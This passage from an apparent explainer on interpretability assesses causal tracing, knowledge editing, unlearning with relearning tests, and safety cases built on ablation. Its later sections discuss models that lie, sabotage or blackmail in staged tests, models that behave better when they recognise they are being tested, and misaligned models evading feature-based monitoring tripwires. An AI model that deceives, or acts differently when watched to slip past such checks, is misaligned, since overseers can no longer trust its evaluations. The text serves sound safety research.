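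That result was almost inevitable because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving very little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and other variants, using four editing methods. Across these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points even though much of the variance remained unexplained. The relationship between tracing and edit success was strongest in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject.

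*Does Localization Inform Editing?* argues that tracing measures where a model carries information about a fact, not where best to intervene. It does not conclude that tracing is wrong. It hypothesizes that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so.

Another possible explanation is that tracing is unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. This is only one fact, but an estimate that varies by eight layers is no basis for choosing a single layer to edit.

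Unreliability can't be the whole explanation, though. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They compared tracing with a knockout that zeroed the MLP outputs in ten adjacent layers. The two methods ranked the layers almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Tracing also predicted very well which layers were best to edit in LLaDA (0.98), but poorly in Dream (0.33), where edits worked across a much wider range of layers. So ablation and restoration can agree on where a model recalls facts without predicting where an edit will succeed. (The high figure for LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. It compares averages over many facts, whereas they asked whether tracing identifies the right layer for a particular fact.)

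All of these studies had to estimate where the knowledge was. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves by training OLMo models on personal details of invented people and letting those texts update only certain randomly chosen weights. They then applied methods for unlearning the details and scored how well each method targeted those weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method suppressed the answers almost as well as an edit confined to the correct weights, but it scored only 0.515. Even when knowledge has a definite location, an edit can change the output while targeting the right weights barely better than chance. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly reports that identifying a planted site accurately did not predict which edit would work better.

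Location may matter more for the quality of an edit than for its immediate success. Boglioni and colleagues confined an edit to the correct weights. After further training on other people's details, the model with this edit leaked the fewest email addresses, but for phone and license numbers the edit was no more robust than the best existing method. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) chose which components to edit according to how models recall facts. For facts about athletes, editing these components damaged other capabilities less than editing the alternatives did, and the edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions. On a more varied set of facts, the choice of components made almost no difference to general knowledge scores. An edit that lasts, generalizes and has few side effects is therefore better evidence about location than one that merely works, though these results are mixed.

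### How an edit can write a behavior in

Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) how an edit can succeed at a component that normally contributes nothing. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works.

A component has two activations, x₁ and x₂. On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower x₁ is 1, and on a prompt about the Colosseum it is −1, but no later component reads it. Later components do read x₂, but it is 0 on both prompts. The model gets the city by another route, which supplies s = 1 for the Eiffel Tower and s = −1 for the Colosseum. Its answer depends on

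s + 2x₂

where a positive value means Paris and a negative one Rome.

Now a researcher intervenes on the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two activations equally. The Colosseum prompt gives (−1, 0), whose component along v is −1/√2. The Eiffel Tower prompt gives (1, 0), whose component is 1/√2. To replace the first component with the second, the researcher adds √2 · v, or (1, 1), which changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). x₂ is now 1, so the answer to the Colosseum prompt becomes −1 + 2 = 1, which is Paris.

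| Intervention | Eiffel Tower prompt | Colosseum prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (Paris) | −1 (Rome) |
| Copy the value along v from the other prompt | −1 (Rome) | 1 (Paris) |
| Set the value along v to zero | 0 (no preference) | 0 (no preference) |
| Copy the whole activation from the other prompt | 1 (Paris) | −1 (Rome) |

Changing the direction controls the answer, and ablating the direction makes the capability collapse. But the last row shows that the component plays no part in the intact model's answer. The intervention used the difference in x₁, which has no effect, to switch on x₂, which is normally inactive.

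Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small's names task. Copying the value along one trained direction in an MLP block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, and copying the block's whole activation slightly increased the preference. A direction in the residual stream, just before the name movers, passed the same checks, since all three versions of the intervention reversed the preference. They also found an effective direction in the MLP block after replacing its weights with random numbers, which can't contain anything the model has learned.

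They also showed that ROME's edits are approximately equivalent to interventions of this kind across many layers of GPT2-XL. Removing the part that later layers can't read left these interventions with almost no effect. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact successfully at layers that didn't seem to store it.

The same explanation limits what follows from Wang and Veitch's result with random heads. Their most cautious reading, that "truthfulness does not appear to be localizable", goes too far. If training can write a preference for true answers into many different heads, its success there is no evidence about where Alpaca normally produces such a preference. The original mechanism could be compact or spread across the whole model. Their experiment is a strong argument against using successful edits as evidence of location, but it gives little reason to conclude that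 truthfulness has no location.

Simple steering still has some value as evidence. It adds a difference that already exists in the head's own output, whereas an optimized edit can add whatever works. Its success at the probed heads is evidence that later layers respond to that difference, provided the steering keeps the output within the head's normal range. To test whether optimized edits use the same route, a researcher could train an edit at a random head and then ablate the 16 probed heads. If the edit still worked, it would not depend on them.

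Joshi and colleagues call a successful steering direction a control handle. They want further evidence before claiming that the model itself uses the direction as an internal variable, such as evidence that the direction works on other kinds of input and combines properly with the model's other computations. Barez and colleagues note that steering directions can fail on new tasks or data.

### Craver's mutual manipulability

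The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind a behavior. Under this test, called *mutual manipulability*, changing either the part or the behavior must change the other. *Manipulationist New Mechanism* illustrates this with imagined experiments on a worm that turns when something touches its head.

| Test | Worm | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part | Silence a touch neuron, touch the head and see whether the worm still turns | Ablate a component |
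| Stimulate the part | Make the neuron fire and see whether the worm turns | Restore or steer a component's activation |
| Change the behavior | Touch the head so that the worm turns, and record the neuron | Change what the model does, and measure the component |

*The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to applying neuroscientific standards to language models, reports that most interpretability studies use only ablation and rarely run the third test. It suggests training a model until it can no longer do the names task, then checking whether the name movers still copy names. A change in those heads would be informative, but no change would be ambiguous, since training might have blocked the answer somewhere else.

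Changing the prompt is an easier version of the third test. Probing comes close to it but can miss the behavior being studied. Wang and Veitch's probes identified heads that respond when Alpaca reads a true answer written by someone else. A researcher would have to record those heads while the model itself gives true and false answers to connect them with truthful behavior.

Philosophers dispute what the third test establishes. A worm's turning isn't separate from the activity of its neurons, so critics object that nobody can change the turning first and then watch it affect the neurons. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, consider the criticism of mutual manipulability decisive. Craver, Glennan and Povich revised the account in 2021, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that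 the revision reduces to causal mediation, where the part is a step between a cause and its effect. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already argued that many of these relations are causal.

For language models, evidence of mediation is most of what researchers need. They can test for it by changing the prompt, checking that the component's activity changes, and then holding the component at its old value to see whether the answer still changes.

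The direction in the Eiffel Tower example would still pass all three of Craver's tests. Setting it to zero destroys the model's preference, copying its value from the other prompt switches the answer, and its value changes with the prompt. To show that the direction is misleading, a researcher has to check whether the activity that varies with the prompt is the same activity that later components use.

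## Unlearning: suppressed capability and removed capability

Developers sometimes want to remove part of a model's knowledge, not just locate it. A model may have memorized private details about people, or have expertise that would help someone build a weapon. Unlearning methods change a trained model to remove such knowledge. Saying that one of these methods has worked means claiming that it permanently removes a capability, which is the strongest of the four claims in the first section.

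After unlearning, a model may score low on the target knowledge because the knowledge is gone, because it remains in the weights but no longer affects the model's answers, or because the model is so damaged that it fails at most tasks.

| | Gone | Present but not expressed | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the target | low | low | low |
| Scores on other tasks | normal | normal | low |
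| Target score after a little retraining | stays low | rises quickly | depends on the damage |

Scores on other tasks reveal general damage. Retraining distinguishes missing knowledge from hidden knowledge, but it can't distinguish hidden knowledge from damage, because a damaged model may also recover quickly. For example, when Zhao and colleagues retrained their damaged LLaMA-2 on Chinese, its English also recovered.

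Some of the other tasks have to be close to the target. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compares unlearned models with models retrained without the deleted data, and finds that they differ mainly on examples that the model represents similarly to the deleted ones. A model that has unlearned virology could therefore lose much of its knowledge of cell biology and still score normally on a broad test of general knowledge.

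### The relearning test and its baseline

A relearning test retrains a model after unlearning and measures how fast the capability returns. The retraining would teach the material to any model, so the proper baseline is a model of the same design that had never been trained on the data, retrained in the same way. If the unlearned model learns the material much faster than this baseline, it still had some of the knowledge.

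In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested an idealized form of unlearning. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text, and another, the oracle, on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' predictions were almost identical. Judged by its outputs on such text, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when they retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. The same happened when they made a model unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

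They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the oracle. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, so imitation didn't cause the bilingual model's faster relearning. That model had kept something in its weights that no longer showed in its outputs.

A possible remedy, then, is to unlearn first and then train a fresh network on the unlearned model's outputs. Knowledge that those outputs don't express is unlikely to reach the new network. In several of the experiments by Lee, Foote and colleagues, networks trained this way relearned nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A version that needs less compute adds noise to the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damage by training the model on its outputs from before the noise was added. At its strongest setting, this version matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60%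 to 80% of the compute.

Training an oracle takes a lot of compute for a large model. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a test that doesn't need one. The researcher divides the facts into two parts that share as little information as possible, unlearns both, retrains the model on the first part and tests it on the second. A model that had lost the second part couldn't relearn it from the first, so it would have to guess. For every method Deeb and Roger tested on knowledge from pretraining, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy, provided that unlearning had left performance on other tasks largely intact.

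The 88% includes correct answers that the model could get by guessing. If a model originally scored 60% on four-option questions, where chance is 25%, keeping 88% of its accuracy would leave it at about 53%, with roughly four fifths of its original margin over chance. This is still strong evidence that the methods mostly hid the knowledge.

The test requires the two parts to be independent. *Mechanistic Unlearning* could not use it for an edit that changed every basketball player's sport to golf, because a model retrained on half of the players would reasonably answer "basketball" for the rest.

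### Why unlearning reverses so easily

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded these activations on the text to be forgotten and computed their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few leading components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components were smaller, but retraining reversed a lower proportion of them.

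A simplified analysis, which treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, gives the share of the change along component k that retraining reverses:

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% of the change along the second.

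Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the average activation and the leading components before computing the unlearning loss. This pushes the changes into directions that retraining reverses slowly. MCU was added to two existing methods. RMU pushes activations on the unwanted text toward a random direction, and MLP Breaking makes the outputs of MLP blocks unlike the original ones. Some runs also used CIR, which removes leading components from the gradient.

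The table gives accuracy on held-out facts before and after retraining on other facts, following Deeb and Roger's design. The facts cover cybersecurity, biology and the dates of twentieth-century events. Guessing would score about 25%.

| | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% | 30.8% → 54.9% |
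| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

RMU lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 65.1% to between 45.5% and 56.8%. Yet most of the unlearned facts were still in the model, since retraining restored them. Adding MCU to RMU made little difference except on dates, where general knowledge also fell further. The combination in the last row worked much better. It kept the MMLU score within 1.3 points of the original, and on biology the retrained model did hardly better than guessing.

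Xiao and colleagues emphasize the gap between the scores before and after retraining, which MCU reduced from 17.0 to 5.7 points on cybersecurity. About half of that reduction comes from a higher starting score. Without MCU, the model started at 20.2%, below the roughly 25% that a model would get by chance if it had forgotten the answers. It may have been avoiding answers it still knew, although a bias toward certain answer letters could also explain the low score. The score after retraining is a better measure, and MCU lowered it by 5.6 points.

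A matched control supports the leading-components explanation. Subtracting 32 random directions instead of the leading ones gave a cybersecurity score of 37.6% after retraining, no better than without MCU. The number of components removed also matters. With only two removed, the biology score recovered to 36.7%, a worse result than without MCU.

Even with the best version, the model kept about a fifth of its original margin over chance on cybersecurity. According to the formula, long enough retraining would also reverse the remaining changes, but Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the gradients along minor components tend to average out, so retraining can't reliably restore them. They leave attacks that use only prompts to future work.

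Fast recovery during retraining is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there, but slow recovery is weaker evidence that it was gone, because the suppression may just be hard to undo. MCU is designed to make changes hard to undo, so its results are clearer evidence of resistance to retraining than of removal.

### Unlearning guided by localization

Another approach is to find the weights that store the knowledge and change only those. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compared three methods of finding these weights with choosing weights at random. They taught two models facts about fictitious authors, then let unlearning change 10% of the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream. Choosing the vectors at random balanced forgetting and retention better than any localization method did, though in one model the lead over the best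 of them was tiny.

The localization methods might have chosen the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained models so that learning facts about some authors could change only a known 10% of the vectors. They then unlearned those facts by changing either these vectors or an equal number of others. Across four unlearning methods and two models, changing the vectors where the facts were stored gave no significant advantage. They conclude that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to be effective.

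This holds for the outputs they measured, but not for removal. When they changed the other vectors, the ones that stored the facts stayed the same. The model must therefore have kept the facts, and a low score in that condition could only mean that the edit suppressed them. Changing the vectors that stored the facts could have removed them, but a relearning test was needed to find out whether it did.

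*Storage Is Not Strategy* also measured immediate results. It planted facts in a model, either in the original weights or in a low-rank update, and could identify the site almost perfectly. The site matched the better place to unlearn for only 17 of 36 facts, because changing the low-rank update worked better for 35 of the 36, wherever the fact was stored. If half of the facts were in each site, the number of matches had to be either 17 or 19. The experiment shows that changing the low-rank update was the better way to make the model forget without side effects, but it gives little information about whether location matters for lasting removal.

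*Mechanistic Unlearning* did test for lasting removal. It compares two ways of choosing which components to edit, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Output tracing selects components by their effect on the final answer, as ablation and causal tracing do. The other method selects the layers that retrieve the fact. For athletes, these are the layers where a probe's accuracy at predicting their sport rises sharply, well before the model prepares its answer.

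The researchers edited the models to give the wrong sport for selected athletes, retrained them on the correct sports of half of those athletes, and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the lost information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the retrieval layers. Probes also showed that, after edits guided by output tracing, the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly. Those edits had mostly changed the later step that turns this information into an answer.

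This is direct evidence that inferences from ablation can mislead someone who wants to remove knowledge. Ablating a component that extracts the answer makes the score collapse, but the knowledge remains upstream, and another prompt or a little retraining can recover it.

The 20% figure needs some caution because it may be below chance. The facts involve only three sports, so a model that knew nothing about the athletes could get about a third right by guessing. If the figure is plain accuracy, the edit presumably taught the model a wrong answer, and low recovery would partly measure how firmly the model had learned it. The comparison also rests on a single task, because on the varied set of facts retraining recovered almost nothing after any of the edits.

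In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a case in which ablation did better than ordinary unlearning. For hundreds of concepts in two open models, they identified the parameter vectors that encode each one. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial attacks.

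When Boglioni and colleagues edited only the weights in which they had planted personal details, the edit resisted retraining better for some kinds of detail but not others. It also harmed general performance less than the best existing method did. So knowing the correct location helps, at least sometimes, but current methods rarely find it. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to confine sensitive knowledge to chosen weights during training than to search for it later.

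### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a form of gradient routing, in which the content of a text determines which weights can learn from it. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology.

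1. On articles labeled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
2. On a tenth of the other articles, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. On the remaining articles, all of the weights learn as usual.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero for good.

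The labels can be imperfect because, once the reserved weights have begun to specialize, unlabeled biology text also changes them more than it changes the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with weights reserved for Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, which was 144 million tokens, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

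For the relearning test, they retrained several versions of the Wikipedia model on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps each version took to match the biology loss of a model trained normally on all of Wikipedia. Two of the comparison models had never seen the biology articles. One was trained on data from a weak filter that excluded only those articles, and the other on data from a strict filter that also excluded medicine, chemistry and earth science.

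| | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model's rapid recovery shows that most of its biology was still there. The SGTM model recovered as slowly as a model that had never seen the articles. (Even strict filtering is only an approximation to that baseline, since articles on other subjects can contain some biology.)

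### Was the SGTM model just worse?

The SGTM model was slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered models, and a weaker model might relearn anything more slowly. Shilov and colleagues therefore retrained the filtered models from earlier checkpoints, where their general performance was about as poor as SGTM's. This follows the same reasoning as a performance-matched lesion.

In this comparison, SGTM took about as many steps as the weakly filtered model and was ahead of the strictly filtered one only for roughly the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore doesn't explain the large difference from RMU, but the exact tie with strict filtering came partly from unequal starting points. SGTM's biology loss also fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's. Shilov and colleagues infer that the ablation removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

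They also checked whether a few words with extremely high losses caused the poor average on biology, and found that the losses had instead risen moderately across many words.

### Why this ablation is better evidence

In most ablation studies, researchers look for components whose removal damages a capability, then treat that damage as evidence that the capability is located there. Shilov and colleagues chose the components before training and controlled which weights the labeled biology articles could change. This gave them a reason, independent of the ablation, to expect biology knowledge in the reserved weights, and the ablation tested whether the training had worked.

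The procedure also makes spoofing less likely, because the rest of the model had already trained with the reserved weights set to zero. That training used only text about other subjects, however, so the ablated model might still have given biological terms absurdly low probabilities. Shilov and colleagues fitted a correction to the model's logits before measuring the loss, which removes simple errors of this kind.

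The weakest point is that the intact model was already poor at biology. Shilov and colleagues convert each loss into the compute that an ordinary model would need to reach it. Before the ablation, the SGTM model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, and after the ablation it was only as good as one trained with 1%. Much of the poor final performance therefore came from restricting what the model could learn in the first place, and less came from deleting what it had learned.

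A looser version of SGTM, which reserves more neurons and lets biology text change some of the shared weights, shows the effect of the ablation more clearly. The equivalent compute for biology was 70% before the ablation and 12% after it, while performance on other subjects stayed close to normal. This model clearly lost a capability when the researchers zeroed the reserved weights. But it kept more biology than the filtered models, which were at about 5%. The relearning results above also come from the stricter version.

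The stricter version also weakened the model somewhat in neighboring subjects. In medicine, chemistry and earth science, the ablated model performed like an ordinary one trained with 62% of the compute, compared with 93% for the weakly filtered model. In history, geography and culture, the loss was equivalent to only about 5% of the compute.

All of these results measure how well small models predict text, not whether they can carry out a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues expect that someone could supply the missing information in a prompt, as with a model trained on filtered data. Because SGTM assigns the location during training, its success doesn't indicate where an ordinary model stores its knowledge of biology, or whether that knowledge is in any small set of weights.

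## Safety cases that rest on knockout experiments

A developer that has removed a dangerous capability from a model will probably cite the result when arguing that the model is safe to release. It may do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several British industries already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could write them.

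A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "releasing this model will not lead to a catastrophe." The developer divides it into narrower claims, such as "nobody will steal the model's weights" and "the model can't help anyone build a biological weapon." An argument connects the evidence to each narrow claim. If the claim is that a model can't help design a pathogen, the evidence might be that it failed 200 laboratory-planning tasks, and the argument would be that a model able to help could do at least some of them. The claim can be false even when the evidence is flawless, because the argument may be wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers can also assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. They give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the entire deployment.

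An *inability argument* holds that a model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without monitoring and with plenty of computing power. A *control argument* holds that outside measures, such as monitoring, would stop it. A *trustworthiness argument* holds that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't. (Clymer and colleagues add a fourth kind, which defers to the judgment of trusted AI advisors.)

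They set out the inability argument in steps:

1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks that a model would have to manage in order to carry out these strategies.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the proxy tasks, and it still fails them.

The argument also assumes that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that later changes to the model won't create it, and that the red team is nearly as good as real users at finding strategies. Clymer and colleagues think this last assumption could be hard to justify, because users may build software around the model that the red team never thought of.

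According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers will probably rely on inability arguments at first, but won't be able to once their models cross dangerous capability thresholds. A safety case can use knockout experiments in any of the three kinds of argument.

| Claim | Experiment | Result that the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer has a dangerous capability (inability) | Ablate or unlearn the capability | The model fails, and keeps failing after retraining |
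| A harmful tendency depends on a known mechanism (control) | Ablate the mechanism | The harmful behavior stops |
| Good behavior doesn't depend on recognizing a test (trustworthiness) | Suppress the model's representation of being tested | The good behavior continues |

The standard for inability is strict because fine-tuning on the proxy tasks amounts to a relearning test. Shilov and colleagues' RMU model would fail this test because it quickly recovered its biology knowledge. Clymer and colleagues in fact list unlearning as an example of a control argument.

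### From tested inputs to every expected condition

Let B be the harmful behavior, S the ablated part, T the set of test inputs and C the set of conditions that the developer expects in deployment. The safety claim and the usual experimental result are then:

- Safety claim: for every condition in C, the model does not do B.
- Knockout result: for most inputs in T, the model without S does not do B.

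The test set T might contain a few thousand prompts, while the deployment conditions C include prompts that nobody has written yet, new software tools and fine-tuning by customers. A result about most cases is also weaker than a claim about every case. And unless the developer releases the ablated model, the experiment was on a different model from the one the claim is about.

More testing narrows this gap very slowly. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n clean trials a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. Suppose a deployment offers a million opportunities for a catastrophic failure and nothing else would prevent the harm. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, p would have to be below one in a billion, and showing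 that would take about three billion clean trials. Other safeguards can greatly reduce this number. But the calculation also assumes that the trials resemble deployment, and Clymer and colleagues warn of "black swans", inputs too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to occur in use.

Knowledge of the mechanism could justify a claim about untested inputs in a way that counting can't. If every route to B passed through S, disabling S would prevent B on those inputs too. But the ablation shows only that the routes the model used on the test inputs passed through S. Generalizing from the test inputs to all of C requires a separate reason to think that no other route exists.

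### A deception feature

Suppose a developer finds a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active when a model lies. Suppose also that the model lies on 400 of 1,000 prompts that give it a reason to lie, but on only 20 after the developer sets the feature to zero. The developer would like to claim that the model's tendency to deceive depends on this feature, but the drop has several other possible explanations.

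| Other explanation | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| The model now writes nonsense or dodges the question | Honest, accurate answers rise from 60% to about 98% |
| Any ablation that does this much general damage would reduce lying | After a performance-matched ablation of random features, the model still lies in about 40% of cases |
| The grader reacts to wording that the feature affects | Graders who check the answers against the facts, without knowing which model wrote them, also find about 2% |
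| The model has lost something that lying requires, such as keeping track of what others believe | It still answers questions about characters' false beliefs in stories |
| The feature responds to these scenarios and not to deception | Lying falls just as far in scenarios with other subjects, wording and motives |
| The tendency is still there but suppressed | After brief retraining on some kinds of lie, other kinds return no faster than they appear in a comparable model that never had the tendency |

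Counting honest answers takes the least work of these checks. If the share of honest answers stays at 60%, the ablation has replaced 380 lies with nonsense or evasion, and the developer has learned little about deception. If the ablation instead left the model unable to keep track of other people's beliefs, the model might really be unable to lie well. That would support an inability claim, although the model would also become worse at many harmless tasks.

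The 20 remaining lies may be concentrated in one kind of situation. Suppose that 25 of the 1,000 prompts give the model a chance to hide its own mistakes, and all 20 lies come from those. The ablated model then lies in 80% of such cases, so the feature evidently isn't needed for that kind of lie. If such cases made up a tenth of real use, the overall rate would be at least 8%, not 2%. Evaluators can't detect this from the average over the test set, but they can by sorting the failures by situation.

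If the result passed every check, the developer could say that this model's lies depend on this feature in scenarios like those tested. That would be useful, and one published sketch of a safety case is an attempt to build on similar findings.

### Features as tripwires

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, Grosse (2024) drafted arguments that Anthropic might use for models capable of catastrophic harm. ASL-4 is a level in the company's safety policy. One sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability, another on control measures and a third on an analysis of the model's incentives. The sketches are not official policy, and Grosse writes that none "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

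In the interpretability sketch, the developer identifies "features of high concern", such as one that represents an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitors them during use. If these features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. The central claim is that the model can't carry out serious sabotage without triggering this monitoring. Part of the evidence is supposed to come from ablation, where researchers would switch off the features in models deliberately trained to misbehave and see whether the misbehavior stops.

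Ablation is better suited to finding a tripwire, a feature monitored for signs of harm, than to localizing a capability. A tripwire has to lie on every route to the harm, but it doesn't matter whether it computes the harmful plan or merely relays it. It must also be inactive in ordinary use. Sabotage surely depends on massive activations, but so does nearly everything else a standard model does, so a tripwire based on them would go off constantly.

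The main difficulty is that a misaligned model might misbehave by a route that doesn't depend on the feature. Suppose researchers train 20 misbehaving models, and switching off the feature stops the misbehavior in all of them. Even if these were a random sample of the misaligned models that training might produce, up to 14% of such models could use another route, since a sample of 20 would miss all of those about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sample wouldn't be random, because one team would have built the models with a few known methods. If the researchers also search for the feature on the same 20 models, they will more easily find one that works on those models than one that works on others. A stronger design would be to choose the feature using ten models and test it on ten built by someone else.

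It isn't clear how to find such features. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that a feature of high concern, by definition, almost never activates in deployment, but the usual methods only find features that activate on some inputs. Researchers could look for them in transcripts of harmful behavior that the model didn't write, or prompt and perturb the model until it misbehaves. All of these approaches depend on the features working the same way in deployment. A reply defending the sketch agrees that this is an open problem and suggests that a combination of features might work better than a single one, for example harmful intent without any sign that the model attributes the thought to a fictional character.

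### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Developers have already used a related intervention on released models. To check whether a model is trustworthy, they place it in staged situations, such as one where it could blackmail someone. A model may behave well only because it recognizes the staging. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly caused the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios because the model often said that it was being tested, according to a passage of the model's system card that Simon Willison quotes.

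For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers tried to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested, both in staged temptations ("honeypots") and in longer audit conversations. Some of the directions they suppressed were features that had become more active during training, including ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and "rationalism and AI safety". *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that others came from contrasting pairs of statements, such as one calling a scenario fiction and one calling it real. The researchers steered the model's activations away from these directions as it ran, then measured how often it mentioned being tested and how often it misbehaved.

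Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware of being tested considerably reduced its mentions of testing and sometimes increased misaligned behavior, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. On tests where the unsteered model had never misbehaved, the rate of misbehavior rose to roughly 8%. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a graph of these results, which moved toward those of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the steering reduced awareness. Anthropic still described Sonnet 4.5 as its "most aligned" model by its own measures.

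This experiment reverses the usual inference from ablation, because the developer hopes that the behavior won't change. If the good behavior had survived completely, that would have been reassuring only to the extent that the steering had really removed the awareness. The rise to 8% is more informative, because it is evidence against the claim that the model's perfect score reflected its character alone.

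The 8% is not a good estimate of how often the model would misbehave in a real situation, though. A model can recognize a test without saying so, as Anthropic suspected Haiku 4.5 of doing, so counting its mentions of testing can miss some of that recognition. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 20% of the cases where it doesn't recognize a test and in none where it does. If steering reduces its actual recognition from 100% to 60%, the measured rate will be 8%, less than half the true rate.

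A rise in blackmail after steering away from "AI safety" could also lead researchers to overestimate the role of test awareness, because the steering might weaken the model's ability to recognize that blackmail is wrong as well as its ability to recognize a test. A researcher could ask the steered model whether blackmail would be acceptable, and could separately steer just as strongly away from unrelated features. If the model still judged blackmail wrong, and the unrelated steering didn't change its behavior, the rise would be much better evidence about test awareness.

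Anthropic ran the same kind of suppression test for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR still considered test awareness a weak point in the company's assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, objects to relying on artificial scenarios without analyzing in depth how awareness affects the model's behavior in them. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about the claim that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals from the assessment, and said its overall confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

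### Reading activations compared with changing them

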